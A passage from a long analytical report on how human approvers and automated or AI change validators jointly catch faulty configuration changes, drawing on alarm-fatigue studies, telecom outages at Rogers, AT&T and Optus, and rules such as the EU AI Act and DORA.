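The comparison is limited because more than half of the controllers' alerts were true, whereas only 4% of the noisy validator's flags would be at ING's base rate. When a conflict was hard to visualise, controllers also relied more on the absence of an alert and complied less with the alerts they received. A routing loop between two IS-IS domains is similarly hard to picture from a few lines of configuration. The study compared only a few centres, so a modest effect could have gone undetected.

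False alarm rates in air traffic control can be much higher. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) examined 315 short-term conflict alerts from a West African control system over 11 months, and experts classified 313 as false. The American results can't show how controllers respond to such alerts, which are even less precise than the noisy validator's flags.

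### Overridden drug alerts

Hospital software warns doctors when a prescription may interact with another drug or trigger an allergy, and doctors override most of these warnings. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found override rates between 46% and 96%.

An override can be the right decision, so such figures don't prove alarm fatigue, though people often cite them as proof. If only 4% of flags are correct, a perfect approver overrides 96% of them. Across the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, the share of overrides that experts judged appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) also warns against equating overrides with fatigue or inattention, since the alert may have been a duplicate or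 the clinician may have known of an exception.

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs* allows a rough estimate of *h*. It covers 24,849 drug interaction alerts in primary care, of which doctors accepted 40%. Reviewers examined 496 overrides and judged 32% of them inappropriate. If the same share applied to all overrides, and every accepted alert was justified, doctors acted on about 68% of the alerts that deserved action, which is below the break-even value of 0.77. The true figure may well differ, because the sample came from the doctors who overrode alerts most often and some of the accepted alerts may have been unnecessary. The study also doesn't show that false alarms caused the inappropriate overrides, because it has no comparison with a system with fewer false alarms.

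Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied the records of 112 clinicians in and around New York. The clinicians' software produced about 1.27 million reminders, for example to vaccinate a patient or order a test. Clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one per visit, and 10% less likely with every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year.

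Clinicians who saw more patients did not accept fewer reminders, and acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time. These results do not support two common explanations, busy schedules and familiarity with the alerts, and suggest that the number of alerts per case and their repetition do more harm. A change validator could reduce both by grouping failures that share a cause and by not repeating a flag that an approver has already dismissed, unless the change or the evidence is new.

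The data can't fully establish this, because Ancker and colleagues did not know which reminders were useful. Clinicians may have accepted fewer simply because more of them were pointless. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) also found that overrides became more likely with each additional alert. It suggests that clinicians may have had good reason to override, because many of the patients had already taken the drug without problems.

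In extreme cases people stop paying attention to alerts altogether. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026), a review of patient monitoring, found mainly negative effects of alerts in 30 of 48 studies. In some hospitals staff ignored alarms that could have indicated a deteriorating patient, or switched them off because they knew the fatigue would be unsustainable.

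### Rare faults are easier to miss

An approver who isn't tired of alarms may still miss faults because they are rare. People who search images for a target miss it more often when it seldom appears, as the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues first demonstrated. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) recounts that people in Wolfe's experiments missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

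Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, found the same effect among experts. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 hospital radiologists. Even with these additions, only about 1% of the images showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory, knowing it was a study, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six readers.

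When an approver reviews only flagged changes, the validator's precision is the share of those changes that have a real fault. The radiologists' results correspond to an *h* of 0.70 when faults are rare and 0.88 when they are common. If approvers behaved similarly, the noisy validator would have a joint detection rate of 66%. Adding the Tencent-like filter would raise this to 73%, even though the filter discards some correct flags. On these figures, removing false alarms would help to catch more faults as well as save time.

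The comparison is only suggestive, because reading a test report differs from searching an image. The two mammogram sessions also differed in more than the share of cancers. But Evans and colleagues note that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the radiologists believed real patients depended on them.

Researchers disagree about why people miss targets more often when they are rare. The traditional explanation is that people demand more evidence before reporting something rare, which also reduces their false alarms. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter on more than 1,400 screens and regularly asked whether their minds had wandered. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the effect.

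An operator would need different remedies for the two causes. An approver whose threshold has risen needs to know how likely a fault really is, while one whose mind wanders needs fewer or more varied cases. In the experiment, people whose minds wandered also took longer to decide that no target was present, so a long review doesn't prove that the approver was careful.

### Trusting a clean result

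The joint model assumed that changes which pass the validator get no further scrutiny. If approvers still stop a share *u* of the faults that the validator missed, then

joint detection rate = *Dh* + (1 − *D*)*u*.

Having a person check passed changes helps the quieter validator more, because it misses more faults that the person might still find. With *u* at 50%, the noisy validator needs an *h* of 0.84 to match the quieter one, instead of 0.77.

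A pass can also make people less careful. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's advice without checking it enough. It can lead an approver to accept a false flag, but a wrongly passed change is more dangerous. Suppose a bank's ordinary review stops 80% of faulty changes, as in the earlier cost example, and the bank adds a validator with SENTRY's detection rate of 63%. If approvers stop 90% of the flagged faults and review passed changes as carefully as before, joint detection rises to 86%. If they approve every passed change, it falls to 57%, which is worse than the 80% without the validator. The validator improves detection only if approvers still stop at least 63% of the faults it passes.

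People who know that an aid often misses problems do check for themselves when it raises no alert. In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, students whose alarm missed 80% of failures caught 95% of those it missed. But *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites research showing that people monitor highly reliable systems less well, particularly if the system does not explain its behaviour. Improving a validator can therefore lower *u*. The loss would be small at Aether's detection rate, since few faults pass, but a validator's detection rate may be much higher on a benchmark than on live changes.

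It may also matter when the approver sees the verdict. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* tested software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, and found that people relied too heavily on its marks. When people used the software to confirm their own judgement, they missed 21% of cancers, compared with 32% when they used it interactively, and they raised no more false alarms. These figures come from two separate experiments, so the comparison is weaker evidence than a single randomised trial. An operator could try the same approach by asking approvers to record their main concern about a change before they see the validator's verdict.

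### What an approver needs to see

An approver who sees only the word "flagged" can't improve on the validator. Guessing which flags to drop would leave precision at 4%. An approver with *h* = 0.9 and *c* = 0.95 multiplies the odds that a blocked change is faulty by *h* / (1 − *c*), or 18, which raises precision to 44%. The approver can reach such a ratio only with information the validator didn't have or didn't use properly.

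The flag itself should include some of that information. The table shows what a flag might contain for the customer-records change, in which the candidate has a wrong netmask and the network map has no filter data for border1.

| Part of the flag | Example |
|---|---|
| Failed check, with the source of the requirement | The partner can't reach the server on port 8443. The ticket asks for this connection. |
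| Raw evidence | The Batfish result, the rule with its netmask, and the time of the network snapshot |
| What the validator could not verify | Whether border1 already lets the server open connections to the partner |
| What would settle the open question | The current filter rules, read directly from border1 |

With this flag, an engineer can confirm the netmask error by reading one line and treat the missing filter data as a separate question. If the flag were only "4 of 12 tests failed, risk high", the engineer would have to find the netmask error and separate it from the missing data.

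*A Framework for LLM Agent-Assisted Network Management with Human-in-the-Loop* (Cui, Xing and Zhang, 2026) proposes a similar record for networks. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper for discussion among network researchers. Under the proposal, systems would record where each piece of evidence came from, when and how they collected it, and which part of the network it covers. The draft also recommends showing what is likely to happen if nobody acts. The framework includes a confidence score from 0 to 100, but Cui and colleagues consider the score insufficient by itself. A low score can result from model uncertainty or old data, and the approver would respond differently to each.

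Software developers who review AI-written code ask for much the same. For *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) held workshops with 17 practitioners. When the practitioners voted on which problems were "dangerous", 12 of the 17 votes went to problems of trust. One complaint was that AI tools present every part of a change with equal confidence. The resulting design shows the risk for each file and line so that reviewers know where to look first. Of 43 people who watched an animated demonstration, 63% expected the design to reduce their effort, but the study did not measure whether they would catch more faults. When Meta gave its engineers a working tool that highlighted risky code, most of those who sent feedback disliked it.

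The approver must also know something the system doesn't. Cui and colleagues mention planned maintenance, exceptions for particular customers and the operator's tolerance for risk, which are often not recorded in any database. An independent approver from another team may lack this knowledge, so they must be able to ask the person who requested the change why a rule is missing.

If four approvers each spend ten minutes reading the evidence for each flag, the noisy validator's 540 flags would take 360 hours of work, or about 16 hours for every correct flag. The 51 flags left after a good filter would take 34 hours. If the operator had only 34 hours for all 540 flags, each approver would have less than a minute per flag, which is too short to read the evidence, however well the report presents it. The queue would also delay the changes behind it.

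Finally, the approver needs the authority to refuse. A person who recognises 90% of flagged faults but is overruled on a fifth of those stops only 72%, which is below the break-even value. In the framework by Cui and colleagues, the operator can approve, reject, modify or defer a change. Deferring is especially useful when evidence is missing, because the approver can wait for the filter rules from border1 instead of guessing. Some operators are also legally required to keep such oversight effective.

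### Measuring approvers with planted faults

None of the validator trials described so far measured *h* or *c*, so an operator that wants to know its own *h* will have to measure it. Bilal and colleagues found that evidence about AI in network and IT operations is fairly strong for systems that only read data, but much less complete for those that come close to changing a configuration.

Incident records can't show *h*, so measuring it requires a deliberate test. Airports use one called threat image projection, in which software inserts a fake weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag. The screener is told immediately afterwards that the image was a test, and in the United States, screeners whose monthly scores are too low must take further training. Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could also use inserted mammograms as a routine audit.

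For change approval, an operator could proceed as follows:

1. Engineers prepare a change with a known fault, run the validator on it and keep the flag and report it produces.
2. They put the change into an approver's normal queue, with a technical block that keeps it out of production whatever the approver decides.
3. They do the same with valid changes that the validator wrongly flagged, in order to measure *c*.
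4. They also insert faulty changes that the validator passed. The share that approvers stop gives *u*.
5. The approver learns about the test after deciding.

A useful estimate of *h* requires many planted faults. If approvers stop 18 of 20, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 97%, so the true value could be below the break-even point of 77%. If they stop 45 of 50, the interval runs from about 79% to 96%, which is above break-even. This result measures the approval process as a whole. With ten approvers, each would see only five of the 50 faults, too few to rate anyone fairly.

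Planting faults can also change how attentive approvers are, which is what the faults are meant to measure. Adding 50 faults to a single queue of 1,000 changes would raise the share of flags with a real fault from 4% to about 12%, and approvers might become more attentive as a result. Spreading the same 50 over 10,000 changes would raise the share only to 5%.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, studied this effect in students searching for letters. Mixing test trials with known targets into the real trials helped students find more of the real targets, but mainly the kind the tests contained. In one experiment, tests that always showed one of two letters did not help students find the other. In another, students found 79% of the frequently tested targets, up from 71% without tests. The rise for the less frequently tested letter,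 from 67% to 70%, could have been chance. Telling students the correct answer after each test improved their performance but was not essential.

An operator that plants only wrong netmasks may therefore train its approvers to find wrong netmasks. The audit would measure a high *h* even though approvers might be no better at spotting a routing loop. Varying the faults helps, but no collection covers faults nobody has thought of. Artificial faults can also be too easy, as they were for the models in Mahmud's test.

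More tests can also make approvers stricter. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for missed rare targets, including slower responses and two people searching together. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also increased false alarms. An operator that plants faults should therefore measure *c* at the same time. With 517 false flags in the queue, a fall in *c* from 95% to 90% would block another 26 valid changes.

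Past incidents make good test cases because the faults are real and most got through an earlier review. The operator has to change names and addresses, as Evans and colleagues did with their patients' details, and avoid giving a case to anyone who worked on the original outage.

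## Approval in critical infrastructure: outages and rules

In many approval systems, the risk rating of a change determines how closely people examine it. A change rated low may skip the laboratory test, the senior approver or the advisory board. If that low rating is wrong, the people who might have stopped the fault never see it, and *u*, the share of missed faults that people still stop, falls towards zero. This happened before a nationwide outage in Canada in 2022 and again in Australia in 2025.

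### The Rogers outage

On 8 July 2022, Rogers Communications' mobile, internet and telephone services failed across Canada. More than 12 million customers lost service, many could not reach 911, and some electronic payment services went down. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent review for the Canadian telecoms regulator, traces the outage to a configuration change that looked routine.

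Rogers was upgrading its core network, which carried the traffic of all these services, in seven phases. It rated the first change High risk and later ones Medium. By the sixth phase, its algorithm, which counted earlier successes in a change's favour, had lowered the rating to Low. The change therefore didn't require extra scrutiny, higher-level approval or a laboratory test. Xona Partners consider that rating contrary to industry norms for a change of this kind.

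In the sixth phase, staff deleted a filter from the distribution routers, which connect customers' access lines to the core. They meant to tidy up the configuration files. The deletion caused the outage in four steps:

1. The distribution routers held a full table of internet routes, which they had learned through BGP, the protocol that separate networks use to exchange routes.
2. The filter limited which of these routes they passed on through OSPF, a protocol for exchanging routes inside one operator's network.
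3. Without the filter, the routers' standard configuration passed on far too many routes.
4. The core routers had no limit on the number of routes they would accept, so they ran out of memory and processing capacity and crashed.

Rogers deleted the filter at 4:43 a.m. Core equipment began failing within two minutes, and by 4:58 the core routers could no longer process traffic.

Full recovery took about 26 hours. The network that engineers used to manage the routers ran over the failed core, so they could not log in remotely. Their phones were on Rogers too, so the company had to send out SIM cards from competitors. Rogers had also made several changes in the same maintenance window. Engineers suspected two of them and first focused on the core routers, although the error was in the distribution routers. They needed about 14 hours to find the cause.

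Rogers has since limited the routing data its core routers accept, built a separate management network and bought backup connections from other providers. It has also expanded laboratory testing and begun to split the core into one network for mobile and one for fixed services. The regulator, the CRTC, accepted in a letter to Rogers that the measures addressed the cause (*Secretary General Letter addressed to Jason Ball*, 2024).

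### What earlier successes prove

A successful phase is some evidence that the next one will succeed, but five successes prove little. If every phase had the same independent chance of failing, five successes in a row would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a chance as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/5) = 45%.

Even fifteen successes would leave an upper limit of 18% on the failure rate. The calculation also assumes that the phases were alike, which they were not. If no earlier phase removed this kind of filter, the earlier successes showed only that the team could carry out other changes.

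Rogers replaced the algorithm after the outage. The new one would have put the filter change in a restricted category and rated it High, which requires a stricter audit and more senior approval. This is a sensible correction, since the rating now depends more on what is being changed. But flagging the change that caused the outage is weak evidence that the algorithm works, because it was redesigned after that outage. Xona Partners call the new algorithm complex and write that it can only be tested in use. The published review gives no figure for how many harmless changes the algorithm also rates High.

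The Aether trial suggests this number could matter. In its filter clean-up scenario, Aether flagged every faulty run but also about 61% of the valid ones. A similar validator might well have stopped the Rogers change, but would probably have stopped many harmless clean-ups too.

### AT&T: the peer review that didn't happen

AT&T, the American mobile operator, had a nationwide outage on 22 February 2024 after nobody carried out a check that its process required. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, found that AT&T put a misconfigured piece of equipment into its network at 2:42 a.m. and that the outage began three minutes later, according to Fierce Network's *FCC says this is what caused AT&T's big outage in February*. Converge Digest reports that the outage blocked more than 92 million calls, including over 25,000 to 911.

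AT&T's procedures required peer review of the configuration before installation. Urgent Communications' *FCC report outlines cause of AT&T’s February outage, impact on FirstNet* quotes the FCC's conclusion that the error went undetected because the installation did not follow those procedures. The FCC's list of causes, which Android Authority reproduces, also includes inadequate laboratory testing and insufficient controls on approval. Tech.co's *The Real Reason Behind the AT&T Outage That Blocked 92M Calls* adds that AT&T's laboratory either did not replicate the live network well enough or did not test the effect on the wider network.

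A better validator would have made no difference at AT&T if engineers could have bypassed it as they bypassed peer review. The deployment system has to block any change that lacks a recorded review. AT&T has since added technical controls and more peer review.

In a notice to operators after the outage, the FCC recommended documented processes for testing and validating changes, and noted that its best practices had been available for almost a decade or more.

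### Optus: an outage caused by caution

On 18 September 2025, many customers of the Australian operator Optus could not reach the emergency number 000 for almost 14 hours. Of 605 calls, 455 failed. RNZ (2025) reports that two of the failed calls resulted in deaths.

Kerry Schott's independent review gives the fullest account of the approval. Optus's board commissioned it, so it is not an official finding. An article in the trade newsletter CommsDay, republished by TelSoc, describes how the error passed each check.

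Optus had asked its contractor Nokia to upgrade the software on 18 firewalls, and the first 15 upgrades had succeeded. An Optus engineer decided to isolate the 16th from live traffic during the work, "to err on the side of caution". None of the six earlier upgrades of the same firewall type had involved isolation. Isolating a firewall is safe only if engineers first divert its traffic, and the change request did not clearly specify this step. Although staff had used a newer procedure at the same site weeks earlier, Nokia then chose a procedure from 2022 that lacked the diversion step, and nobody caught the error in three peer reviews.

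Nokia rated the change "urgent" and "no impact", so it bypassed a deeper engineering review. The firewall was also not labeled high-risk, so the change did not go to the senior change advisory board.

Ordinary calls soon went through by another route, but emergency calls did not. A general connectivity test would therefore have passed, as one could have in the SRv6 blackhole. Only a test of emergency calls through that firewall would have exposed the fault.

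The first alert sounded minutes after the work began, and Nokia's staff dismissed it as a side effect of the planned change. After a second alert, Optus asked whether the firewall work was responsible, but nobody investigated. Optus monitored emergency calls only as a national total, which hid the regional failure. After the Rogers outage, Xona Partners advised operators to suppress unnecessary alarms during changes. The Optus case shows that this is hard to do safely, because an alarm that looks like a side effect may be the only sign of a fault.

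Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), a blog post about the review, objects that Schott blames careless staff without asking why their decisions made sense to them. The engineer who did the work followed the procedure correctly, and colleagues had approved it. The review does not explain why Nokia chose the 2022 version, which is a serious gap for anyone who wants to prevent another outage. If staff chose "no impact" because the form made it the easiest option, a validator that relied on the same form would repeat their mistake.

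ACMA (2026), the Australian communications regulator, alleges that Optus breached its emergency call obligations on 1,005 occasions. The case concerns the failed calls rather than the change approval. Each alleged breach carries a maximum penalty of A$250,000, so the theoretical total is about A$251 million, which gives some idea of how large *L*, the loss from a fault that goes live, can be. The court has not yet ruled.

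### A router forced onto a faulty line

The most recent case has an official finding, although it concerns the installation more than its approval. On 13 November 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped all departures for four hours, and airlines cancelled more than 16,000 flights. Gulf News' *How a router installation in rural Arkansas brought US air travel* reports FAA head Bryan Bedford's explanation to Congress. Technicians had failed to install a router in October. In November a technician "ultimately forced through" the installation without knowing that the fibre line had a fault. This set off a flood of messages on a backup copper line. The contractor, L3Harris, instead emphasised an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent change from copper to fibre.

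Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told senators that the FAA must supervise its contractors more strictly (Scripps News, *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed*, 2026). Marsh (2026) reports in *Sources dispute FAA’s account of oversight before nationwide ground stop* that sources contradict the agency's account of how closely it had supervised this installation.

### What a stricter validator could have caught

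| Outage | Failure before the change | Could a validator have flagged it? | What it could not have fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogers, 2022 | A Low rating removed the laboratory test and senior approval | Yes, if it checked how many routes the core would receive | Core routers without a limit, and a management network that failed with them |
| AT&T, 2024 | Nobody carried out the required peer review | Yes, if engineers could not bypass it | Systems that could not handle all phones reconnecting at once |
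| Optus, 2025 | A "no impact" rating, and no step to divert traffic | Yes, by comparing the request with earlier upgrades | Dismissed alerts and monitoring that hid regional failures |
| US air traffic, 2026 | A second attempt after a failed one | Perhaps, if it had the record of the first attempt | An unknown fault in the fibre line |

Lowering a threshold would have helped most at Rogers and Optus, where a low rating let the change skip further checks. But the validator would also have needed the right test. A digital twin that calculates routes without modelling the routers' memory could show every destination as reachable after the Rogers change, so somebody has to include the memory limit in the test plan.

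Additional flags also don't help an operator that ignores existing ones. Information Age's *Telstra ignored warning signs before massive outage* (2026) reports that Telstra, another Australian operator, repeatedly overlooked a known bug in its network.

These cases can't show how strict a validator should be, because all of them are misses. Regulators do not investigate valid changes that an operator held up needlessly, so this kind of record never includes false alarms and seems to support flagging more changes.

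### Rules that keep a person in the decision

Four sets of rules and guidance affect who may approve a change to critical infrastructure, but none specifies a minimum detection rate or a maximum false alarm rate.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also mentions automation bias. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act requires two people to confirm a result only for certain biometric identification systems.

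An AI validator is not automatically high-risk under the Act. The critical-infrastructure category covers safety components in the operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. It does not name railways or banks. The Act also exempts some systems that only prepare a human decision or do not materially influence it. A validator that only drafts a test report is more likely to qualify for this exemption than one that automatically releases the changes it passes.

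Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without giving a number. Suppliers must declare their accuracy figures in the instructions for use, but they could perhaps comply by declaring only overall accuracy, which would leave buyers without a detection rate. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 for the listed categories, including critical infrastructure, and to August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

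For banks, the main rule is the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025. Firms must record, test, assess, approve, implement and verify every change to their IT systems in a controlled way, based on risk. The rules apply whether or not a firm uses AI. Delegated Regulation 2024/1774, which sets the independence requirement for approvers, also lets firms complete the approval of emergency changes after they go live, which can avoid delaying an urgent security fix.

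ING's four-eye principle is one way to meet that requirement, although the regulation does not specify how many reviewers are needed. A second reviewer adds little if both reviewers miss the same thing, as happened in all three peer reviews at Optus.

The CIP-010 standard requires operators in the North American power grid to keep a record of the approved configuration of important control systems and to authorise and document any departure from it. Before a change, operators must determine which security controls it could affect, and afterwards they must verify that those controls still work. For the most critical systems, they must also test the change first, normally in an environment that models the live one. These tests concern cybersecurity, so a change could satisfy CIP-010 and still cause an outage.

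The guidance most directly about AI is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The US cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and partner agencies in several other countries published it in December 2025. Operational technology means the systems that control physical equipment, such as pumps and circuit breakers. In this non-binding guidance, the agencies advise operators to keep people responsible for safety decisions, test AI before using it on live equipment, and make sure the plant can continue safely if the AI fails. They are especially sceptical of letting LLMs make safety decisions.

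The rules mostly govern who decides and what records they keep, so an operator can comply with all four and still have a validator that misses a third of faults or flags half of all valid changes. Regulators have some reason not to set a fixed error rate, because a reasonable rate depends on how damaging an outage would be and how much time is available for review. They could still require operators to measure and report how often their validators miss faults and flag valid changes.

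### Do approval boards reduce failures?

The best-known evidence against change advisory boards comes from DevOps Research and Assessment, a Google research group that surveys software teams. Its 2019 *Accelerate State of DevOps* report found that organisations requiring approval from an external board or a senior manager were 2.6 times as likely to be among the poorest performers in software delivery. The researchers found no evidence that such approval was associated with fewer failed changes. They recommend peer review within the team, supported by automated tests.

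This may be because a board far from the work has little time and little information about each change. But the survey answers are self-reported, and organisations with riskier systems may be more likely to set up boards. Suppose 3% of the changes at one company are faulty and its board stops a third of them, while another company has no board and only 2% of its changes are faulty. Both would report a failure rate of 2%, so comparing them would not show the board's benefit.

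Regulated operators can also argue that they need evidence of independent approval and that their outages cost more than an ordinary website's. The official reviews partly support them. Xona Partners recommend that engineering, operations and project teams all help audit configuration changes, and that equipment vendors take part for critical systems.

Both sides want someone other than its author to check a change, so they disagree less than they appear to. The FCC criticised AT&T for skipping peer review, the kind of check the survey researchers favour. At Optus, peer review failed and the senior board never saw the change. Nobody knows whether the board would have noticed the missing step. An operator could reserve its board for changes that affect several teams or could bring down a whole service, and leave the rest to a peer and a validator, provided the rating that separates the two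 groups is reliable.

### Staged rollout and rollback

An operator can also limit the damage from a faulty change that was approved. In a staged rollout, engineers apply a change to a small part of the system and watch the results before extending it. If they see a problem, they roll the change back.

Suppose the first stage affects a share *q* of the service, and monitoring catches a fault before the next stage with probability *m*. If losses are proportional to the share affected, the expected loss from a fault is

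*L* × [*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *m*)].

With *q* at 1% and *m* at 90%, a $100,000 outage costs about $10,900 on average. The earlier break-even risk of 2.5%, which included the cost of a two-day delay, therefore rises to about 19%. For changes that engineers can stage and monitor well, an operator can accept a less strict validator and hold fewer valid changes.

The benefit depends on *m*. Optus upgraded its firewalls one at a time, which should have contained the damage, and service returned within minutes once engineers unlocked the gateway. But nobody recognised the fault for almost 14 hours, so neither the staging nor the easy rollback helped much. Monitoring by region, with test calls to the emergency number, would have raised *m* considerably.

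Staging also fails when a fault spreads beyond the part that engineers changed. At Rogers, core equipment began failing within two minutes of the first change to a distribution router, because routers pass routing information to each other automatically. The seven phases offered no protection, since each was a different change. A limit on incoming routes is more useful because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing the fault.

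Rollback may also be impossible if the change cuts off access to the equipment. For this case, many routers offer automatic rollback, which restores the old configuration unless the engineer confirms the new one within a set time. Rogers had not configured this feature on the routers concerned. Xona Partners consider it unclear whether automatic rollback would have helped with the distribution routers. An engineer who still had access and saw nothing wrong might have confirmed the change before the core failed.

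Even a successful rollback may leave the service down. AT&T reversed its change in about two hours but needed at least 12 hours to restore service, because so many phones reconnecting at once overloaded its registration systems. Rogers avoided this problem by letting phones reconnect gradually, which it had learned to do from an earlier outage in April 2021.

Some changes have effects that no rollback can reverse. If a faulty release sends payments twice, restoring the old software does not bring the money back. Deleting a database column destroys its contents unless someone has kept a copy. Operators can make some of these changes safer by keeping the old data for a few weeks or holding payments briefly before sending them. Where that isn't possible, the checks before deployment have to catch the fault, so a false alarm is easier to justify.
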